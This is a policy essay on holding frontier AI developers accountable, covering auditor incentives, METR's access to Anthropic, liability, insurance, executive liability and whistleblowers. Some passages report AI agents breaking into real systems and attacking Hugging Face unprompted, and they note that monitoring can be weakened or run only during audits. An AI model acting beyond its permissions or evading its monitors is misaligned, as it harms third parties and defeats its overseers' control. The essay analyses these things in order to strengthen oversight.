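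Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The false reports were therefore mostly due to the incentives, and Gujarat could not have solved the problem just by finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, survey teams found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a truthful report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

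Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though they found separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and even with re-checks, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. About 30 per cent of the plants under the new system still filed no audit in either year, roughly as many as under the old system.

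### What AI regulators could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because there are so few frontier developers to collect from. A regulator could charge each one a fee, perhaps in proportion to its computing power, and use the money to pay auditors. The developers would still fund the audits, but none could withhold payment over a bad report.

Random assignment requires a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can judge whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control. If a regulator rotated auditors from a short list, the developer would know roughly whom to expect and could keep on good terms with all of them.

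Re-checks would suit some AI tests better than others. If an auditor reports that a filter blocks 98 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests, a second auditor can send the same requests and compare the results. But a judgement about a model's overall risk can't be checked by repeating a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree widely, and if a regulator paid them for agreeing, each might write what they expected the other to write.

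Gujarat's regulator also had a pollution limit to enforce and punished plants for breaking it. SB 53 leaves developers to define acceptable risk in their own frameworks, so a truthful audit under that law could find a model dangerous without finding a violation. Giving auditors better incentives would then mainly help inform the public. That is useful, but the dirtiest plants in Gujarat presumably cut their emissions because they feared punishment.

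### Regulatory markets

Some scholars want private organisations to write the detailed standards as well as check them. Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as *regulatory markets*, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. The private bodies, called *independent verification organisations* in most of these proposals, would compete to certify that developers meet the government's safety goals.

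The case for verification organisations starts from the dilemma Ziosi and colleagues described, between writing detailed rules too early and waiting too long. A verification organisation would write the rules that SB 53 leaves to developers. It would know the technology better than a legislature and could revise its standards without a new law. Supporters expect competition to keep it from falling behind.

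AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also published, describes three versions.

| | Connecticut | California (SB 813) | Congress (FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, as a multiyear pilot | Failed in 2026 | Introduced in the House |
| Who approves the verifiers | Consumer protection department, up to five | Attorney general | Federal licence |
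| Effect on developers | Certification helps in court but does not fully protect | Meeting the verifier's standards would have given a shield from injury lawsuits | The largest developers would have to retain a verifier, which would report to federal overseers |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study the model.

### Would developers hire their own referees?

The essay's objection is that under these frameworks developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. Competition then becomes a problem because it improves whatever the buyer cares about, and a developer wants a quick certificate that doesn't delay a launch. In Gujarat, competition between auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

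Protection from lawsuits makes a certificate from a lenient verifier more valuable. If a developer expected to lose $200 million to lawsuits over a new model, complete protection would be worth up to $200 million, and the developer could justify spending heavily to find a verifier willing to pass the model. People injured by the model would lose their claims because of a certificate from a verifier they had no part in choosing. Connecticut's version carries less of this risk because a court can still find a certified developer liable.

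Supporters of regulatory markets can answer that the licence changes the incentives. In Hadfield's scheme, the government holds private regulators accountable for safety, so a regulator that passed dangerous models could lose its licence and all its clients, a much larger penalty than losing one contract. But Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, and 29 per cent of audits still contained false readings. Auditors reported more truthfully in a system where someone remeasured the pollution.

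A government that licensed verifiers would therefore need staff who could repeat part of their work. This weakens the argument that private bodies can make up for the state's lack of expertise, though checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than auditing every developer. The government could also assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund. This would remove some of the competition that supporters of private verification count on, but that competition does little for safety while developers are the customers. The essay argues for mandatory insurance instead, under which insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

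### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent auditor can report only on what it has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

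Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so a determined developer might still fool its auditor even under the recommended audits.

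Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to have access, in proportion to the audit's purpose, to a model's internal workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. If an auditor approved a monitor in March and the developer replaced it in April, a certificate fixed for one year would mislead people for most of its term.

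The paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The United States has had a body of this kind for financial auditors since 2002. Congress did not make auditor rotation mandatory, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it.

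### METR's two looks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an evaluator's access can vary within a single company.

On 20 October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

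The three reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the legal power to suppress this embarrassing review but allowed its publication.

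The other project was much more thorough. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

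Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

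Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone worried about a race should take it seriously. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was necessary for safety.

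Deep access still revealed a detail that the public report had blurred. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been literally true, but only someone with the private version could have known how close it was to being false.

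That small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

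Preparing for an outside check can help too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Who sets the terms?

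On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

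Giving up the veto is an improvement, because a company with a veto can suppress a whole investigation. But the right to redact may matter more in practice. Anthropic used neither power on the October review, which was based on a single document. In November, when METR had seen far more, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, and the decision is not proof of how it split its computing power. But Brundage and his co-authors think auditors should see this information, and it would have helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic's spending matched its public statements about safety.

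Anthropic mentioned its work with METR alongside its promise in the White House Accord to use an external auditor or evaluator. But *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement on the Alignment Forum, says METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A company can therefore meet the accord's wording with an evaluator that has no agreed standard to audit against and no power to make the company change anything.

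### Is access a kind of payment?

METR took no fee from Anthropic for the November assessment, though the company let it use its models for free. Unlike an auditor in Gujarat, METR therefore had no contract to lose, but it could lose the access it needs for this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted its willingness to criticize redactions might affect its future access to companies. Only a few developers work at the frontier, so if one refused access, METR could not study a large part of what it exists to study.

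Anthropic's own criteria partly address this problem by requiring that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily passes the financial test, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its permission clearly depends on the company partly for its operations.

So far, this dependence doesn't seem to have made METR timid. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR published both its original and updated reviews and said it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). It then got more access. Five days after the October announcement, it published the harsh review of the August report. With Redwood Research, another AI safety group, it also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

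These results come from an unusual time, however. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had just promised the president an outside check, so expelling a respected evaluator would have been embarrassing. A company under less scrutiny could be less patient. It could also avoid open conflict by giving the best access to the evaluator it finds easiest to work with. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to others. Several evaluators can catch one another's mistakes, but only if the company doesn't choose which of them sees the difficult evidence.

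Dependence could also affect the questions an evaluator asks, which is harder to detect than a softened conclusion. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the November assessment. An evaluator that expects a refusal may not ask, and readers will not learn of the omission. Career prospects can have a similar effect. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR followed good practice by disclosing this and having a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but so few people have the right skills that the situation could recur.

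Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment shows that they can be extensive, because the evidence most useful for checking METR was often what Anthropic most wanted to keep from competitors.

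A regulator could see that evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. Anthropic worries about accelerating its rivals, but that gives it little reason to withhold material from officials who are bound to secrecy. If the law also gave evaluators a right of entry and let the regulator choose them, METR could criticize a redaction without risking its future access.

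## Can executives, owners and insurers be made to bear the cost?

An inspector with a right of entry might find that a developer had removed a safeguard, but this won't deter developers unless someone has to pay as a result. Fines under laws such as California's SB 53 are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Claims by injured people can be much larger because they grow with the harm.

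Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has injured. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the developer took less care than it should have and that this caused their injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would count harm to others as its own financial loss, so officials would not have to work out which safeguards were worth their cost. This incentive stops working once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

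### A $100 billion company and a $1 trillion accident

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the possible liability as $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $100 billion and a 4 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $3 billion would halve the risk and reduce the expected harm by $20 billion, so society should want it. But under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its assets. It expects the safeguard to save it only 2 per cent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so it does without it.

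Shavell showed that a negligence rule can produce more care than strict liability when the injurer cannot pay for all the harm. If the courts regard the safeguard as sufficient care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. A developer with $100 billion in assets then saves its whole expected liability of 4 per cent of that sum, or $4 billion, which makes the safeguard worth buying. With only $50 billion in assets, it would save $2 billion and skip the safeguard under either rule.

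The negligence rule also has drawbacks. Victims of a careful developer get no compensation, and courts have to decide how much care was enough when AI developers themselves disagree about that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation would reduce the legal exposure of responsible developers. That seems right, since good records let a developer show what it did, but they also help the victims of careless developers.

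The $100 billion figure is realistic for a large developer. Anthropic raised about $117 billion in November 2026, and its market value was many times higher. But market value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a $1 trillion accident might eliminate those profits, so victims could not count on collecting that amount.

### Why the owners can still come out ahead

Limited liability means that shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts. They can lose at most the value of their shares, but their potential gains have no limit.

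Suppose the $100 billion company is considering a launch that has a 90 per cent chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 10 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion accident. On average, the owners gain $18 billion and lose $10 billion, for a net gain of $8 billion. Everyone else loses an average of $90 billion. The owners' average net gain would be the same if the accident did $10 trillion of harm.

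Owners can limit their losses further by taking dividends in good years or by putting the most dangerous work in a subsidiary with little money of its own. Courts occasionally make a parent company or shareholder pay a company's debts, but usually only when someone has abused the company's separate legal status.

Without limited liability, a pension fund with a few shares in a developer could lose everything it owned, and hardly anyone would finance a large company. Shavell suggests extending liability to people connected with the injurer, which reduces risk to the extent that they have assets and can control what the injurer does. Most of Anthropic's public shareholders lack that control, but its founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, come much closer to having it.

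### AI liability law in 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays when AI causes harm. Victims rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or what a developer owes to a stranger its model harms.

The SAFE AI Act would shift some of the cost to developers by making them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious regime. It would suit a case like Hugging Face's, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company without being told to. It fits less well when a model helps a terrorist who asked for help, because a person then commits the harmful act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan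 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so states could presumably go further.

Other proposals would also make it easier to sue. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties harmed by AI agents. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies, but that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

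The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has written a model state bill that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would also void contracts that make someone else cover a frontier developer's liability. Without that rule, a developer with a popular model could make its business customers pay for its mistakes.

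None of this gives the developer more money to pay with. Another bill, the federal AI LEAD Act, comes closer to solving that problem. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the bill, a company that deploys an AI system might be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This could make business customers more careful about whose model they buy. But if an accident has bankrupted a frontier developer, a travel agency that used its chatbot is unlikely to be able to pay the rest.

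Some bills would reduce liability. Under Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI supported the bill, which counts at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, as critical. The bill would protect a developer that had been careless but not reckless, as well as one that might reasonably want protection from ruin over an accident it could not have foreseen. In the $1 trillion example, the developer would no longer save $4 billion by adopting the safeguard, unless a court was likely to find it reckless to operate without one.

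Europe also has a gap in its liability rules. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the summer's incidents with AI agents. A revised directive on defective products, which expressly covers software, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will help people injured by defective products, but it is poorly suited to accidents with models that developers are still testing.

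Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. If a test reveals a serious risk, a victim's lawyer can later show the results to a jury. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, and calls it "in certain respects perverse" to govern them only through liability after the fact. He wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. Compulsory tests would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because developers could no longer choose not to run them.

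### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the nonprofits cite past incidents and statements by the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, about the danger to civilisation.

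The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, one of the two statutes that California's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later. They call five practices unlawful, including the use of AI to improve itself and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

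A court order can avoid the judgment-proof problem because it applies before the harm occurs, and a company does not need $1 trillion to obey it. But the suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if the practice has cost them money or property, which is hard to show when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe. The executives' warnings suggest that the companies foresaw the danger, but they do not prove that training a particular model is unlawful today. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported on them the next day.

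State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge could grant orders like these without stopping the whole industry, though nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned.

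### Insurance as a price on risk

If the law required the $100 billion developer to insure itself against the full $1 trillion in harm, the developer would have to pay for the risk before any accident. A fair premium would equal the expected harm, which is $40 billion without the safeguard and $20 billion with it. The developer would therefore spend $3 billion on the safeguard to save $20 billion in premiums. It might also decide that the model was not worth selling with either premium, which would be the right decision if its profits could not cover the expected harm.

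Such a developer would not buy full cover voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium would pay for harm to other people that the developer could not have paid for itself. Shavell found that an injurer in this position who cares only about average gains will buy no insurance.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance to private verifiers, and insurance has improved safety in other fields. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes commercial building owners who install new roofs to get better rates, and cyber insurers who refuse clients with poor security.

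But a roof is easier for an insurer to check than an AI developer's day-to-day care. Shavell showed that if insurers cannot observe how careful a client is, compulsory full insurance makes the client less careful. In one of his examples, a power company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It may then cut back on inspections and staff training, because the insurer will pay for an accident and cannot see the cuts. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer has a filter, but it would have much more trouble noticing that a manager had started granting careless exemptions from it. To notice that, it would need the kind of access that METR had to negotiate with Anthropic.

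Insurers also lack data. They can price car insurance because they have millions of crashes to study, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and each new model differs from the ones involved in past incidents. An insurer that overestimates the risk will lose clients to competitors with lower estimates, so competition could push premiums below the expected cost of claims.

Many clients may also suffer losses at once. Insurers normally rely on one client's losses being largely independent of another's, but Tomei and his co-authors warn that a failure in a widely used model could spread through many industries. Some insurers would therefore rather exclude the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A law that required insurance would have to forbid such exclusions,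 or developers would buy policies that left out the risks the law was meant to cover.

A $1 trillion accident would be too large for the insurance industry. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide were roughly $140 billion in 2024. A government could require less cover, but the developer would then ignore any harm above that amount. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argues that insurance requirements can also shut out firms with few assets, even when their work is worth the risk. In AI this would favour the largest developers.

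### What nuclear insurance covers

In the 1950s, private American companies did not want to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the companies' liability and guarantee some compensation for victims.

The operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all American operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. Together these sums come to about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further damage, but not to pay for it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, nowhere near the limit of the private cover. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan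 cost well over $100 billion, far more than the American scheme could pay.

The shared layer is the most interesting part for AI because it gives each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects all their plants. But about 90 American reactors share the cost, and AI has only a few frontier developers. If five developers promised $10 billion each, they would cover 5 per cent of a $1 trillion accident.

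The cap on nuclear liability is also a subsidy, since operators do not pay for the risk of a very large accident. The United States combines the cap with a regulator that licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at each plant. A similar cap for AI developers, without such a regulator, would give them the same protection with less supervision.

### Four ways to hold managers responsible

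A manager who expects to leave before an accident happens may not worry much about what it will cost the company. Shavell therefore includes criminal liability among his remedies. The threat of prison may make people take more care when the threat of losing their assets is not enough. Four existing sets of rules hold individuals accountable for what their company does.

| Rule | Who is liable | What the authorities must prove | Use |
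|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | Officers with authority over the violation | The officer could have prevented or corrected it; no knowledge or intent needed | A small number of cases, mostly for minor offences |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (US) | Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies | For criminal penalties, that the officer knew the certified report broke the rules | Officers certify every quarter; prosecutions are rare |
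| Senior Managers Regime (Britain) | Named senior managers of financial firms | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Few fines since 2016 |
| Deliberate misconduct rule (US nuclear industry) | Anyone working for a licensed company or its contractors | The person knowingly caused a violation or gave false information | Several actions in a typical year, often bans from nuclear work |

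*United States v. Park* (1975) is the leading case on the criminal liability of corporate officers. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in two of its warehouses, warned him, and found rodents again in one of them on a later visit. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

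Park was fined $250, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months each over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine covers food, drugs and some environmental offences. It would apply to an AI executive only if a legislature first made the underlying conduct a crime.

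After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's reports and its internal controls over them. Knowingly certifying a report that breaks the rules can bring 10 years in prison, or 20 if it is wilful. But in 2005 a jury acquitted the first chief executive tried under the act, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. The requirement probably does more good before a report comes out, because chief executives who have to sign it will want written assurances from their subordinates. The chief executive of an AI company could similarly certify each quarter that the safeguards in its safety framework were working and that nobody had switched them off, though this would achieve little if the framework was vague.

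In a British bank, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so a manager cannot easily claim that a failure was someone else's job. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. An executive who launches an AI model because a colleague says the filters work makes a similar mistake. Britain also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision, but nobody appears to have faced trial for it.

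The nuclear rule applies to people much lower in the company. In 2001, the US regulator wanted the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut it down for an inspection. The company persuaded the regulator to wait until February 2002, partly by making false statements about earlier inspections. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two of its engineers and acquitted a contractor, but no top executive stood trial, although the company had profited from the delay.

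### Who paid for the Volkswagen fraud?

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked properly during the test but were much weaker on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Running the controls all the time would have worn out parts or used up a fluid that owners had to refill, which would have made the cars harder to sell. An AI developer could similarly run its monitors at full strength only during audits.

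The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Its shareholders, including people who had bought shares without knowing about the software, bore these costs.

American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer, got 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, the manager of an environmental office in Michigan, got seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, pleaded guilty in 2023 to letting sales continue after the scandal broke. He received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine. In May 2025, a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison for up to four and a half years.

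Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, has not been convicted. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. In a 2021 settlement, he agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, and insurers that covered its executives agreed to pay about €270 million. Some shareholders challenged the settlement in court.

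The people who went to prison worked well below the top, and the longest German sentence came almost ten years after the discovery. The courts may still have been fair, because engineers who design a deception leave better evidence than a chief executive who may only have demanded results. But an executive can learn from this to ask for a cheap, clean engine and avoid hearing how the engineers made it. A rule like the one in *Park* removes much of the benefit of not knowing. The insurers' large share also means that executives who are held personally liable may not pay out of their own pockets unless the law limits what a company or its insurer can pay for them.

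### Taking back pay

A company can give executives a financial reason to be cautious without waiting for a prosecutor. It can defer part of their pay for several years and cancel it if a problem emerges, or include a clawback in their contracts, which lets it take back money it has already paid.

After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay for its chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million for Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. But the board acted only after a public scandal, and by then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees, many of them junior staff trying to meet their managers' sales targets.

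American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover some of their executives' bonuses if they correct their accounts, even when the executive did nothing wrong. Anthropic has had to comply since its shares began trading. The rule covers pay based on financial results, so an executive who removed a safeguard without misstating the accounts would keep the bonus. British regulators used to make the most senior bankers wait up to eight years for part of their bonuses, but cut the maximum wait to four years in 2025, partly to help London compete with other financial centres.

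Bonuses are also too small to matter much to the founders of AI companies. Each Anthropic founder will still have about $4 billion in shares after the promised donations. If an early launch raised the share price by 2 per cent, a founder would gain $80 million, so the certain loss of a $5 million bonus would not deter them. Losing a quarter of the shares would cost $1 billion, and an 8 per cent chance of that would offset the gain.

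Founders would have to agree in advance to forfeit shares if they improperly removed a safeguard, because a company cannot simply confiscate shares they already own. Someone other than the founders would then have to decide whether a removal was improper. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make that decision.

### Should AI executives be personally liable?

SB 53 fines developers rather than their managers, and the SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed making executives and board members of companies that build the most powerful systems personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

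Plaintiffs are already suing executives under existing law. The Florida Attorney General is suing Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, alleging that he "personally directed" the design and safety policies of ChatGPT. A group of authors has named Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, both co-founders of Anthropic, in a copyright suit, according to a press release carried by Eagle Country. An officer is generally liable for a wrong he took part in or ordered, but not merely because he runs the company. These suits therefore depend on evidence of what each man did, which gives executives a reason to put fewer instructions in writing.

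A common objection is that personal liability drives away careful people. Someone who takes the danger seriously might refuse a job that could end in prison if a model behaves unpredictably, and a more reckless candidate might accept it. The risk is greatest under a rule like *Park*, which can punish people who did not know about the violation, and smaller under the British rule, which protects managers who took reasonable steps. When Britain's bank regulator reviewed its regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. The firms had a reason to give their own regulator a positive answer, but British banks have evidently continued to find managers.

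The danger that subordinates will take the blame is better documented, with examples at Davis-Besse, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. An AI company could increase this danger by appointing a head of safety who signs every certificate but cannot stop a launch. The law should therefore make whoever has the final say over a launch liable. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, that was the chief executive or a delegate. If only the delegate were liable, a chief executive could avoid liability by delegating the decision, so both should be liable.

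## Are employees free to report that a safeguard was bypassed?

A prosecutor who wants to hold a chief executive liable for removing a safeguard has to find out who ordered the removal and who knew about it. Most of the witnesses are employees. An engineer may notice that a monitor has stopped sending alerts, while an outside evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show. An employee who reports this kind of information to a regulator, another outside body or the public is a *whistleblower*.

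Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, who cite the New York Times. On the day of that letter, 29 October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. Catching an attack is easier in a replay, because the engineers know what happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had found a real weakness that OpenAI could have fixed.

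### What reporting can cost

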